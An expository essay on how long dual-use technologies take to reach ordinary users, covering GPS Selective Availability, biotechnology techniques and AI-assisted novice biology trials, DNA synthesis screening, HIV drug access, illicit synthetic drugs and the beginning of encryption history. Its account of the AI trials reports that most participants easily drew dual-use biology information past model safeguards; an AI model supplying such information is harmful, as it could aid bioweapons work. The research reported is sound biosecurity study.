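Each GPS satellite broadcasts its position and the time. A receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies this by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. With the distances to four satellites, it can work out its position and the error in its own clock. An error of a millionth of a second in a satellite's clock makes the measured distance wrong by about 300 metres.

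From 1990 the US Defense Department deliberately made the civilian GPS service less accurate. A feature called Selective Availability added an irregular error to the timing of the civilian signal. A timing error of a third of a millionth of a second puts a measured distance wrong by 100 metres. Military users of the same satellites had a separate, more precise service that required authorised decryption equipment, as the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) explains.

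The Defense Department could also reverse its decisions about the error. It switched the error off in August 1990 and restored it in July 1991, according to *Selective Availability* by Spirent, which makes equipment for testing receivers. The Gulf War took place during that period. The army was short of military receivers, and many American soldiers navigated with civilian ones, so an error meant for enemies would have affected them too.

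In 1996 Clinton announced that he intended to end Selective Availability by 2006, with yearly reviews from 2000. *GPS SA Event Talking Points* (2000), a government briefing, records the decision to end it immediately after the first review. The error was removed from every satellite just after midnight, Washington time, on 2 May 2000, and existing receivers became more accurate without any modification.

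*Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability* gave the official forecast that civilian accuracy would improve fivefold, from within 100 metres to within 20. Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, promised accuracy up to ten times better. *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability* reports an even smaller error than either predicted, 2.8 metres, although this comes from a single receiver over a few hours.

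The first GPS satellite went into orbit in 1978, and the undegraded signal became permanently available to civilians 22 years later. That single figure is misleading because civilian access was interrupted. Civilians who could afford a receiver had the better signal in the 1980s, lost it in 1990, regained it for eleven months and then went without it for almost nine years. A lag normally ends once people have a capability, but the provider of a service can restart the lag by withdrawing access.

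### How civilians removed the error

Long before 2000, many civilians could get around Selective Availability by using differential GPS. In this method, a reference station stands at a precisely surveyed point, so its operators know its true distance from each satellite. If a satellite's signal makes that distance appear 40 metres too long, the station broadcasts a correction of minus 40 metres, and receivers in the region apply it. This worked well because the error was in the satellite's signal, so it was almost the same for every receiver in the area. The error kept changing, so stations had to send new corrections frequently.

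The US Coast Guard ran such a network for ships, so one part of the government was removing an error that another part had added. *Selective Availability*, a page on the government's GPS website, puts the accuracy of the Coast Guard service at 1 to 3 metres and says that the switch-off should have made little difference to it. Ordinary receivers improved to between 10 and 20 metres. A ship using the corrections in 1999 therefore knew its position more accurately than a hiker with an uncorrected receiver did after May 2000. *GPS Accuracy*, also from the government, says that such systems can give civilians better accuracy than the military's own service.

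By the late 1990s, Selective Availability mainly affected people who couldn't get corrections. It probably still hindered some hostile users, since a correction helps only a receiver that can pick it up and is reasonably close to the reference station. But a government that wanted to guide weapons could set up its own station, and had far more reason to do so than an ordinary civilian user.

### What the providers could control

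The Pentagon understood the value of keeping customers dependent on a service. Its representative at the 1993 hearing, Frank Horton, said the United States should meet foreign demand by first offering pictures from its own satellites, then complete satellites, and only in exceptional cases the technology to build them. A customer who buys pictures learns little about how to build a camera, and the supplier can stop selling.

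That power is limited because nobody can recall a picture after selling it. The Defense Department affected every receiver immediately when it made GPS less accurate, but an order to stop photographing a port leaves earlier pictures of the port in circulation. Using the power also causes political problems. When the United States attacked Afghanistan in October 2001, the government bought exclusive rights to the Ikonos satellite's pictures of the area instead of invoking shutter control. This worked only because no other company was yet selling pictures as sharp.

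Another weakness of Selective Availability was that the Defense Department could apply it only to the whole world at once, so degrading the signal for an enemy also degraded it for the growing number of businesses that relied on GPS. The military therefore turned to methods of denying GPS within a combat zone while leaving the signal intact elsewhere. With these methods, it could still restrict hostile users after it stopped degrading the public signal.

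A service that its provider can degrade also gives large customers a reason to build their own. Russia already had a rival navigation system, and European governments were planning one when Clinton ended Selective Availability. Some observers thought the announcement was meant to undercut the Europeans, according to Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000), although others suspected it was meant to help Vice President Al Gore's campaign. If the aim was to keep Europe dependent on GPS, it failed, and Europe and China now operate their own global systems. In 2007 the US government decided to buy its next generation of GPS satellites without Selective Availability, partly because civilian users still worried that it might return.

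## Laboratory biotechnology

Biologists usually publish a new laboratory technique in enough detail for other laboratories to repeat it. Its inventors cannot withdraw it later in the way the US Defense Department withdrew the more accurate GPS signal from civilians. Most techniques serve medicine and research, but some would also help someone make a dangerous pathogen or toxin. People with little training have typically been able to use a technique about 13 years after its invention, and some recent ones after only four or five. There is less evidence on whether they could combine many techniques into a harmful project, and that evidence is more disputed.

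### Twenty-two techniques from 1937 to 2012

The most useful measurements come from a study by Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy in Maryland, funded by the US Department of Homeland Security. *The Accelerating Pace of the Democratization of Biotechnology* (Jackson, Sumner and colleagues, 2019) traces the histories of 22 techniques, from protein purification (1937) to CRISPR gene editing (2012). For each technique, the researchers searched scientific papers, company histories and course materials for dated milestones, such as the first repetition in another laboratory and the first sale of a kit.

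They also graded the skill and money a user needed at each milestone as very high, high, medium or low. Very high skill meant several people with advanced experience, medium skill meant a bachelor's degree or the equivalent, and low skill meant nothing beyond secondary-school biology. Low cost meant the user did not need an established facility.

| Access stage | Milestone | Median, years | PCR (1985), years | CRISPR (2012), years |
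|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Replication | Another laboratory repeats it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3. Sale or service | Companies sell materials or equipment | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 3. Sale or service | Companies perform it for a fee | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| 4. Ordinary use | Low cost | 12 | 3 | 4 |
| 4. Ordinary use | Low skill | 13 | 6 | 4 |

Other laboratories repeated more than three-quarters of the techniques within a year and all of them within four years. The time taken to reach the later stages varied much more. Low-skill use took 4 years for CRISPR and 40 for growing mammalian cells. The medians for these stages are also based on fewer cases, because Jackson and colleagues found a low-skill date for only 17 techniques and a low-cost date for 14.

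The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) copies a chosen stretch of DNA millions of times through repeated heating and cooling. The table grades it as cheap by 1988, which means that someone could use it without an established facility, but not necessarily that they could buy the equipment out of an ordinary income. *DIY-Bio* (Keulartz and van den Belt, 2016), a review of the amateur biology movement that emerged around 2008, reports that a PCR machine still cost about $5,000 or more in 2009. That year an amateur, Kay Aull, found a 1990s model on eBay for $59 and used it in a bedroom closet to test for a hereditary disease that ran in the family. In 2011 two hobbyists introduced a kit for a new machine at $600. For an amateur who wanted new equipment, the lag was therefore closer to 26 years than to 3.

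CRISPR lets biologists alter a gene by cutting DNA at a chosen place. Two earlier methods, zinc-finger nucleases (2001) and TALEN (2010), could also do this but needed a specially made protein for each target. CRISPR needs only a new guide molecule, which is much easier to make. Other laboratories reproduced the method within the year, companies sold materials for it a year later, and universities were teaching it in practical classes by 2015. This report gives no date for low-skill use of the two earlier methods. How quickly a technique spreads seems to depend a good deal on how easy it is to use, as well as on when it was invented.

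### A lag that halves every 26 years

Jackson and colleagues plotted the lag of each technique against its year of invention and fitted an exponential curve:

lag = e^(a − b × year)

Here a sets the height of the curve and b sets how fast it falls. For low-skill use, the fitted curve gives a lag of 4.3 years for a technique invented in 2020 and 3.3 years for one invented in 2030. These two forecasts imply that b = ln(4.3 / 3.3) / 10, or about 0.0265. The lag therefore shrinks by about 2.6% with each later year of invention and halves about every 26 years (ln 2 / 0.0265). The same curve gives a lag of 39 years for a technique invented in 1937 and 11 years for one invented in 1985.

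The time before a new technique is available as a paid service is falling faster, by about 4% a year. It is forecast to be 2.2 years for a technique from 2020 and 1.5 years for one from 2030. If that is right, people who can't perform a new technique will usually be able to pay a company to do it before they could learn it themselves.

The curves fit some milestones much better than others. R², the share of the variation that a curve explains, is 0.81 for paid services, 0.63 for low skill and only 0.18 for medium cost. Even where the fit is fairly good, some techniques fall far from the curve. PCR and phage display, a method of finding proteins that bind to a chosen target, both date from 1985, but PCR took 6 years to reach low-skill users and phage display took 24.

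The usual bias towards short lags among recent inventions is a more serious problem. A study published in 2019 could not have found a lag of more than seven years for CRISPR. Three of the nine techniques invented after 1985 have no date for reaching low-skill users, compared with two of the thirteen older ones. If those three eventually reach such users, their lags will be longer than most of those recorded for recent techniques.

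The techniques invented by 1985 allow a rough check, because each had at least 34 years to reach low-skill users before the study appeared. When the same curve is fitted to the eleven that have a low-skill date, the lag falls by 2.0% a year and halves about every 34 years, with an R² of 0.32. With so few points, that fall is not statistically significant at the 5% level. Extending this curve gives a lag of about 6 years for a technique invented in 2020, instead of 4.3. The lag has probably been shrinking, but the halving time of 26 years is much less certain than the formula makes it look.

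Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that they included only techniques that progressed and that, among recent techniques, they could include only those that progressed quickly. They consider this a minor limitation because the trend holds across the whole period. The check above weakly supports the direction of the trend. It can't account for the techniques that never progressed, so these medians, like most averages for technology in general, describe only the successes.

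They also argue that their dates are, if anything, too late, because a missing record could only make a milestone appear later than it was. This reasonably defends the claim that lags were short, but not the claim that they shrank over time. Records from the 1950s are probably harder to find online than records from 2005, so missing records would lengthen the older lags most and make the decline look steeper than it was.

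The researchers graded skill and cost using their own judgement. They point out that these grades show much the same trend as objective milestones, such as the first university class, but the two kinds of evidence overlap heavily. For 11 of the 17 techniques with a low-skill date, that date is also the year of the first university laboratory class. Students in such a class have an instructor and an equipped room, and someone else has usually prepared the materials and checked that the exercise works. "Low skill" in these data therefore often means only that a beginner can perform the technique with help.

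Beumer (2021), in *Democratizing biotechnology requires more than availability*, objected to the word "democratization", not to the dates. Beumer wrote that scholars of science and society use the word to mean involving the public in decisions about a technology, including which problems deserve solving. Treating access as democracy assumes that the technology is desirable, which is often what people disagree about. Jackson and colleagues replied that they had meant only the dictionary sense of making something available to all people. That sense is enough for measuring a diffusion lag, but Beumer's objection still matters for dual-use techniques, because wider access to them can do harm as well as good.

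### From single techniques to a whole project

In 2002 Eckard Wimmer's team at Stony Brook, New York, reported making poliovirus from synthetic DNA. In January 2018 David Evans's team at the University of Alberta published the synthesis of horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus. Critics thought that publishing each paper would help people with bad intentions, and that the horsepox paper also brought the recreation of smallpox closer. Wimmer's defenders said the world needed the warning. Evans's defenders argued that such work was already known to be possible and that it might lead to a safer vaccine.

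Both teams had long experience with the kind of virus they made. The papers therefore showed what specialists could do, but not how soon others could do the same. Kathleen Vogel, who studies science and security policy, examined the poliovirus work and argued in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) that it had depended on skills developed over years in the laboratory. In Vogel's view, American threat assessments focused too much on the published method and too little on the people who used it.

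Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* extends this argument about tacit knowledge from single experiments to whole weapons programmes. Its main example is the Soviet anthrax weapon, which was designed at a Russian institute. The institute sent detailed protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, but the staff there could not produce the weapon until some of the designers came to work beside them. They then needed three more years to adapt the process to the site. Production took five years in all, and the result differed from the original, as the British atomic bomb had differed from the American one.

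In this account, some of the missing knowledge was held collectively by teams that had worked together for years, and much of it disappeared when they broke up. Once it has an organism, a weapons programme must still get through several stages, each with its own specialists and ways to fail. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley therefore objects to threat assessments that look only at the first stage, where new techniques help most. Secrecy adds to the difficulty, since people hiding from police or inspectors cannot easily recruit experts or ask for advice.

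The Stepnogorsk case is good evidence that instructions alone are not enough for a factory. It is weaker evidence about a small group that wants to do serious harm once and does not need industrial quantities or reliable weapons. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, reject the idea that tacit knowledge is a strong barrier. They argue that language can convey what a technical project needs to succeed, and cite a Norwegian extremist who carried out the complex chemistry for a bomb. In their view, AI models could already guide a motivated person in 2024. They based this conclusion on what the models wrote and did not observe beginners trying to use it.

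Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) challenge the idea of tacit knowledge in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They write for SecureBio, an organisation that works to prevent biological catastrophes. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and how to follow a whole procedure in weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They add that about 131,500 people received biology degrees in the United States in 2022, so basic laboratory skill is not rare.

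These estimates are the judgement of experienced scientists, not measurements, but the distinction is useful because much of the disagreement is about which skills a harmful project would need. Jia and colleagues think the simplest route would need only the basic ones, whereas Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks any real project would run into problems that require the rest. Even the rapid spread of single techniques doesn't show which view is right.

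### Trials of AI help for beginners

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, might supply some of the missing expertise, and researchers have begun to test this with controlled trials. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial in a physical laboratory, run in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either only the internet or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters off. For eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in.

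AI made no significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Many more people could carry out a single technique than complete the whole project. In the group without AI, 55% succeeded at growing cells, which was one of the three tasks.

People with AI did do better on some smaller measures. In the cell-growing task, 69% of them succeeded, about six days sooner on average than the other group, although the difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. They were also ahead on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled all the tasks, and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more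 helpful than any single AI model.

The trial was less decisive than its size suggests. Its designers had expected 40% of the AI group and 19% of the internet group to complete the core tasks, but so few people in either group did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they worked on the tasks separately instead of carrying one product through from start to finish. A real project would therefore be harder than the trial, with or without AI.

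AI made a much bigger difference in biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 beginners written questions and programming problems in biology, with up to 13 hours for some of them. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also scored higher than experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. The models alone often did better than the beginners using them, so the beginners were not using the models as well as they could have. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards.

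A later analysis of the laboratory trial complicates one explanation for the contrast, that AI can supply knowledge but not the manual skill that laboratory work needs. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In one task, the original analysis indicated that 56 people in the AI group had chosen the right materials but only 12 had succeeded, which suggested that poor technique had stopped the rest. The notebooks showed that only 29 had tried an approach that could have worked, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded.

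The other participants had failed at a step that required no manual skill, and the models had often given wrong advice. The 41% figure probably overstates what the whole group could have done with good advice, because people who found a workable approach may also have been more careful at the bench. Even so, the reanalysis makes the trial less reassuring. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, and they expect that a new trial could find a larger benefit. The 2025 result does not measure how much current models can help a beginner.

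Automation could also reduce the need for manual skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments and run the equipment. People still had to build the laboratory, prepare its chemicals and deal with some breakdowns. The demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, and nobody tested whether beginners could use the system for dangerous work. Using such a laboratory is more like buying a service than learning a skill, and the operator can refuse a request.

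### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Chemists first made short strands of synthetic DNA in 1955. Jackson and colleagues date the first commercial products to 25 years later and the first paid services to 29 years later, but they found no date at which people with little skill could use the technique. Most biologists order their DNA from a company, and this is one of the few points at which a supplier can stop a project. The company can screen an order before filling it, by comparing the requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checking that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it.

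Screening of synthetic DNA orders was voluntary in the United States for years. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces the rules from the government's first guidance in 2010 through a 2017 update of the industry's own standards. In April 2024 the White House made screening a condition of federal research money. Recipients could buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from suppliers that followed the rules. A May 2025 order required agencies to revise or replace this framework, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office.

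The replacement came on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its terms. Suppliers to federally funded biologists must use screening software that a federal standards agency has tested, verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines, which let a laboratory make DNA without placing an order, must not run any job that approved software has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under set conditions. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

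The policy does not cover companies, private laboratories or individuals who take no federal money. NTI, a non-profit organisation that campaigns for tighter controls, concedes that suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may screen everyone anyway, but those that sell only to private buyers have little reason to pay for it. Two bills before Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to the rest of the market, and major American suppliers have endorsed legislation of this kind. In June 2026, scientists, national security experts and former White House officials also called for mandatory screening in *Open Letter* (2026), which appeared in GEN, a biotechnology trade publication.

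The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have their own screening initiatives. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) suggests that foreign suppliers may also adopt American requirements to keep selling to American customers. This incentive would be strongest for large companies with international business. A supplier that sells only in countries without such rules would have no commercial reason to follow them.

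## Medicines and illicit drugs

More parties control access to a new medicine than to synthetic DNA. A regulator decides whether a company may sell it, a patent holder decides who may copy it, and usually a doctor decides who may take it. These controls do little to stop someone who is willing to make or buy the same molecule illegally. A drug can therefore have two diffusion lags, a lawful one that ends when patients can get it through the medical system and an unlawful one that ends when people can get it outside that system. The lawful lag is often a decade or two. The unlawful lag can be much longer, and drugs that no regulator ever approved can also reach the public this way.

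### From patent to pharmacy shelf

A company usually applies for a patent soon after it finds a promising molecule, long before it knows whether the drug works. The application must describe the invention well enough for a specialist to reproduce it, so other chemists can often copy a drug years before anyone may sell it. The company then tests the drug in animals and in three phases of human trials, each larger than the last. It uses the first phase to find a safe dose, the second to look for signs that the drug works, and the third to compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment.

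A new drug takes about ten years on average to go from patent application to approval, according to research cited in *Patents and the Global Diffusion of New Drugs* (Cockburn, Lanjouw and Schankerman, 2016). Trials take up most of that time. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to decide on most new drugs within about a year of receiving the company's results.

Patents now last 20 years from application in most countries, but a drug typically goes on sale about ten years after the application, which leaves about ten years of protected sales. The United States and the European Union can add up to five years to make up for time lost in testing. Once protection ends, other manufacturers can sell generics, copies with the same active ingredient. They must show that the body absorbs the copy in the same way, but they don't have to repeat the large trials. Cheap copies therefore typically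 appear 20 to 25 years after the patent application.

The last step, which many drugs never reach, is the switch from prescription to over-the-counter sale. A regulator must first accept that people can use the drug safely without a doctor. The painkiller ibuprofen made the switch in Britain in 1983, 14 years after it first went on sale there.

### Launches in 76 countries

A drug can go on sale in one country years before it reaches another. Lovastatin, a cholesterol drug, went on sale in Egypt in 1999, twelve years after American regulators approved it. To study how common such delays are, Cockburn and colleagues tracked 642 drugs across up to 76 countries. All the drugs were first launched between 1983 and 2002. They defined the launch lag as the time between a drug's first launch anywhere and its first appearance in a given country, as either a branded product or a generic.

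The analysis includes drugs that had not yet reached a country when the data ended, so it avoids the usual bias towards short lags. Ten years after a drug's first launch, companies had made only 41% of the possible launches in other countries, and after twenty years still less than half. A quarter of the drugs had reached the average high-income country within two years, but reaching that share took nine years in low-income countries.

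To separate the effects of policy from those of wealth and population, the study estimated a hazard model:

h(t) = α t^(α − 1) e^(xβ)

Here h(t) is the rate at which drugs that have not yet reached a country arrive there, t years after their first launch. The country's policies and other characteristics are x, and β measures their effects. The estimate of α was about 0.61. Because this is below 1, the chance of a launch falls with time, so a drug that does not reach a country early may never reach it. A policy with coefficient β multiplies the typical lag by e^(−β/α).

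Cockburn and colleagues report that long product patents, which protect the molecule itself for at least 18 years, cut the lag by about 55% compared with no product patents. That figure is a difference in logarithms, and with their β of 0.335 the formula gives a lag 42% shorter. The effect shrinks to 31% in a fuller model that includes health spending, the age of the population and the quality of government. In the simulation based on that model, it takes 4.6 years for a quarter of drugs to arrive in a country with neither patents nor price controls, 3.2 years with long product patents and 6.0 years with strict price controls. Product patents of 12 years or less made little difference, which is unsurprising if ten of those years pass before approval.

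Whatever leads a government to adopt strong patents might also attract drug companies, so the study also compared countries with themselves before and after a change of policy. Long product patents still went with faster launches, and price controls with slower ones. The study also predicted countries' policies from features of their political systems, such as how hard it is to change policy. The estimated effects became much larger, with long product patents cutting the lag by 69% and price controls more than doubling it. The direction of these effects is more credible than their size, because this second check works only if political systems affect drug launches solely through these policies.

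The finding is compatible with the complaint that patents keep medicines from the poor, because a launch is only the first sale, at any price and in any quantity. A company will pay for local approval and distribution sooner if it expects high prices. Drugs also arrived sooner in countries with greater income inequality, probably because a rich minority could afford them. A patent can therefore make a drug available sooner and still delay its adoption by most patients.

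### HIV treatment after 1996

That second delay can be long, as it was for HIV treatment. In 1996, doctors learned at a conference in Vancouver that combinations of antiretroviral drugs could make the fatal infection manageable. The drugs soon became available in rich countries. But in 2000 they still cost $10,000 to $15,000 per patient per year, and only one in a thousand people with HIV in Africa was taking them, according to *Driving a decade of change* ('t Hoen, Berger and colleagues, 2011).

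Antiretroviral drugs for HIV were not hard to copy. India's 1970 patent law did not allow patents on medicines themselves, and the country did not have to introduce them until 2005, so Indian companies could legally make their own versions. In February 2001 one of them, Cipla, offered a three-drug combination for $350 per patient per year to the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) and for $600 to governments. MSF's *AIDS Triple Therapy for Less than $1 a Day* (2001) put the American price of the same combination at about $10,400. Senegal was paying between $1,008 and $1,821 under a discount scheme run with the patent holders. *The first decade of antiretroviral therapy in Africa* (Ford, Calmy and Mills, 2011) reports that competition among generic producers then cut the price of standard treatment to almost $50 within ten years.

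Treatment spread much more slowly than prices fell. The worldwide figures below come from *Global HIV statistics*, published by UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV. Those for 2000 and 2005 are from the 2025 edition, and the later ones are from the 2026 edition.

| Year | People on treatment (millions) | Share of all people with HIV |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.37 | 1% |
| 2005 | 1.6 | 5% |
| 2010 | 7.7 | 24% |
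| 2015 | 16.8 | 47% |
| 2020 | 26.3 | 68% |
| 2025 | 32.1 | 78% |

Half of all people with HIV were on treatment by about 2016, 20 years after the Vancouver conference and 15 after Cipla's offer. These shares make the early years look somewhat worse than they were, because guidelines then recommended treatment only for people whose immune systems the virus had already weakened. But most of those people also went untreated. Under the World Health Organization's 2009 guidelines, more than 14 million people needed treatment urgently, and over nine million of them were not getting it.

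Part of the delay was legal. In South Africa, the branded version of one drug, stavudine, cost 34 times as much as the generic, but a patent prevented the use of the generic. Drug companies had also sued the South African government in 1998 over a law meant to make cheap medicines easier to obtain. They dropped the case in April 2001 after a public outcry. That November, World Trade Organization members declared that governments could interpret patent rules in a way that protected public health. 't Hoen and colleagues regard this declaration as essential to the large-scale purchase of generics that followed.

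Even $350 a year was too much for most patients and health ministries in poor countries. *Medicines and vaccines for the world's poorest* found that only about 300,000 of the six million people who could have benefited immediately were getting the drugs, although Indian companies were by then quoting $140. UN agencies, academics and major donors had argued that governments would do more good by spending the money on prevention. This changed when the Global Fund, an international financing body, and PEPFAR, an American government programme, began to pay for treatment. Funding for HIV programmes in low- and middle-income countries rose from $5.1 billion in 2000 to $16.7 billion in 2010. Generics rose from 15% of the antiretrovirals PEPFAR bought in 2005 to 89% in 2008.

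Health services also had to be able to deliver the treatment. In rich countries, specialists prescribed the drugs and monitored patients with regular laboratory tests, but Malawi had one-hundredth as many doctors per person as the United States. African programmes trained nurses to manage routine cases and stopped requiring some of the tests. Indian manufacturers helped by putting three drugs into one pill. In rich countries, three companies held the patents on those drugs, and the first three-in-one pill to combine different companies' patented drugs appeared there only in 2006.

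The delay each obstacle caused is hard to estimate, because prices, funding and methods of care all changed at about the same time. Brazil, however, made its own versions of drugs that were not under patent there, paid for treatment through a national programme, and had reportedly halved its AIDS deaths by the time of Cipla's offer. A government with factories, money and a working health service could therefore avoid much of the delay. Most African governments had to wait for all of these to come from abroad.

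They also remain vulnerable to funding decisions made elsewhere. International funding for HIV programmes fell by 18% in 2025, according to UNAIDS's *Global HIV & AIDS statistics*, although the number of people on treatment still rose slightly.

### Drugs that lay unused for decades

Illicit suppliers were not faster than legal ones in the case of three well-known synthetic drugs, even though they need no approval and ignore patents.

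| Drug | First made | Approved as a medicine | First known supply outside medicine | Wide supply outside medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fentanyl and its variants | 1959 or 1960 | 1968 in the United States (about 9 years) | 1978 or 1979 (about 19 years) | 2013 to 2018 (over 50 years) |
| Nitazenes | 1950s | Never | 1998 (about 40 years) | From 2019 (about 60 years) |
| JWH-018 | 1995 | Never | By 2008 (13 years) | 2008 to 2010 (13 to 15 years) |

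Fentanyl is an opioid painkiller 50 to 100 times as potent as morphine. *An Expanding World of Novel Psychoactive Substances* dates the first illicit variant to California in 1978, while *The Evolving Regulatory Landscape for Fentanyl* gives 1979. Outbreaks stayed small for decades. RAND (2019), an American research organisation, explains that one or a few capable chemists made the drug each time, so the police could end an outbreak by finding them. American deaths involving fentanyl and other synthetic opioids then rose from about 3,000 in 2013 to more than 30,000 in 2018.

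The Swiss company CIBA made the nitazenes, another family of opioids, while looking for new painkillers. No regulator approved any of them, because they were addictive and could stop a patient's breathing. *Nitazenes*, a review of the family, mentions only two cases of use outside research before 2019: a cluster in Moscow in 1998, in which ten people died, and a person in Utah who made some privately in 2003. In 2019 one nitazene, isotonitazene, appeared in Europe, Canada and the United States. By February 2026 laboratories had identified nitazenes in over 30 countries and reported 34 variants, according to *Price of Nitazenes for Sale on Cryptomarkets and Surface Web Shops*.

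JWH-018 imitates the main active ingredient of cannabis. An undergraduate made it in the laboratory of the American chemist John W. Huffman, who wanted to learn how the structure of such compounds affects their action. Huffman recalled in BeyondTHC's *the inadvertent inventor of spice* that a paper published the structure in 1997 or 1998, and that a German blogger told him in December 2008 that people were adding it to herbal mixtures. Shops and websites sold these mixtures as incense "not for human consumption", under names such as Spice. A survey that year found Spice products in 21 of 30 European countries, although *European dimension of cannabinoid-like products use* notes that laboratories had confirmed synthetic cannabinoids in only eight. The United States did not ban JWH-018 by name until March 2011, so this early trade can be called unlawful only loosely.

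Most of the thousands of psychoactive substances in the scientific literature have never had an illicit market. The table includes only substances that have, so its dates do not describe a typical compound.

### Why they spread when they did

Publication does not explain the timing, since chemists could read about all three drugs long before anyone sold them widely. Legal bans don't explain the delay either, because only two nitazenes came under international control in 1961, and dealers ignored the uncontrolled ones just as completely.

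Low demand is a better explanation, provided it means low demand for the kind of effect a drug has, since demand for a specific molecule can be close to zero until dealers switch to it. *The Evolving Regulatory Landscape for Fentanyl* attributes the drug's rise in the United States mainly to demand, as people addicted to prescription opioids turned to cheaper and stronger synthetic ones. RAND's *The Future of Fentanyl and Other Synthetic Opioids* concludes that suppliers' decisions drove the spread, rather than users' preferences, because dealers used synthetic opioids to cut costs or get around drug laws. These accounts are partly compatible, because the United States had many people dependent on opioids, and dealers could sell them fentanyl whether or not they wanted it in particular. Many people harmed by nitazenes also seem to have taken them unknowingly, in other drugs.

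Dealers could also get supplies more easily. RAND found that poor regulation of China's chemical and pharmaceutical industries allowed producers to advertise synthetic opioids and ship them to buyers anywhere in the world. A dealer no longer had to know a capable chemist, much as a biologist can now pay a company to perform a new technique. The internet probably helped suppliers find forgotten compounds too. According to *Old Drugs and New Challenges*, hardly anyone outside specialised opioid research remembered nitazenes until they appeared on the street.

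Bans on one drug can create a market for another. Nitazenes are not chemically related to fentanyl, so the bans on all fentanyl variants that the United States introduced in February 2018 and China in May 2019 did not cover them. *Collaborative harm reduction efforts lead to the first detection of 5-cyano isotodesnitazene* states that restrictions on fentanyl led to the emergence of nitazenes. *Detection of Nitazenes (2-Benzylbenzimidazoles)* describes only an association, and the timing cannot establish more than that.

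The evidence for substitution is stronger for synthetic cannabinoids. The United States banned JWH-018 and four similar compounds in March 2011. *The Spicy Story of Cannabimimetic Indoles* (Howlett, Thomas and Huffman, 2021) reports that these five accounted for 76% of the herbal products that American laboratories tested and reported in 2010, and 20% in 2011. But the total number of reports rose roughly tenfold, to over 22,000, as manufacturers replaced the banned compounds with new ones. If both percentages refer to the same kind of report, findings of the banned five rose from about 1,800 to about 4,400. Some of that increase may reflect more police attention and testing, and the 2011 figures include two months before the ban. The ban's effect on which compounds suppliers sold is much clearer than its effect on how much they sold. Germany faced the same problem and banned whole groups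 of related substances. Such a ban covers slightly altered versions of a molecule, but suppliers can still move to a different chemical family, as they did with the nitazenes.

### Whom the gatekeepers delay

Approval rules and patents reliably delay access to drugs for hospitals, health ministries and aid programmes, because these buyers operate openly and have a lot to lose by breaking the law. Legal barriers kept generic HIV drugs from such buyers until courts, companies or governments removed the barriers, even though the drugs could have saved lives.

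Enforcement could also delay illicit suppliers while the supply depended on a few chemists. The earlier fentanyl outbreaks ended because police could arrest the people making the drug. Arrests could no longer stop the supply once many producers could serve a large existing market. RAND found that fentanyl could then spread through a local market within a few years. The decades before that provide little evidence of how well the controls worked, since hardly anyone tried to evade them for most of that time.

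Authorised access can even lag behind unauthorised access. Naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses, has been sold in the United States since 1971. The FDA first approved a version for over-the-counter sale in March 2023, ten years after deaths from illicit fentanyl began to rise steeply. By then, states had partly got around the prescription requirement by letting pharmacists supply naloxone to people without an individual prescription.

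## Encryption

Encryption is a dual-use technology because it protects bank transfers and medical records but also hides the plans of criminals and hostile armies. An encryption method is information, so anyone with a copy can make more for almost nothing, while illegal drugs have to be made and shipped. British intelligence had a workable form of public-key encryption in 1973, and researchers outside government reinvented it within four years. Most web traffic was not encrypted until about four decades later.

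### From GCHQ to the web browser

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange encrypted messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key encryption gives each person a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and a related private key, which decrypts it. Strangers can therefore communicate securely without meeting first.

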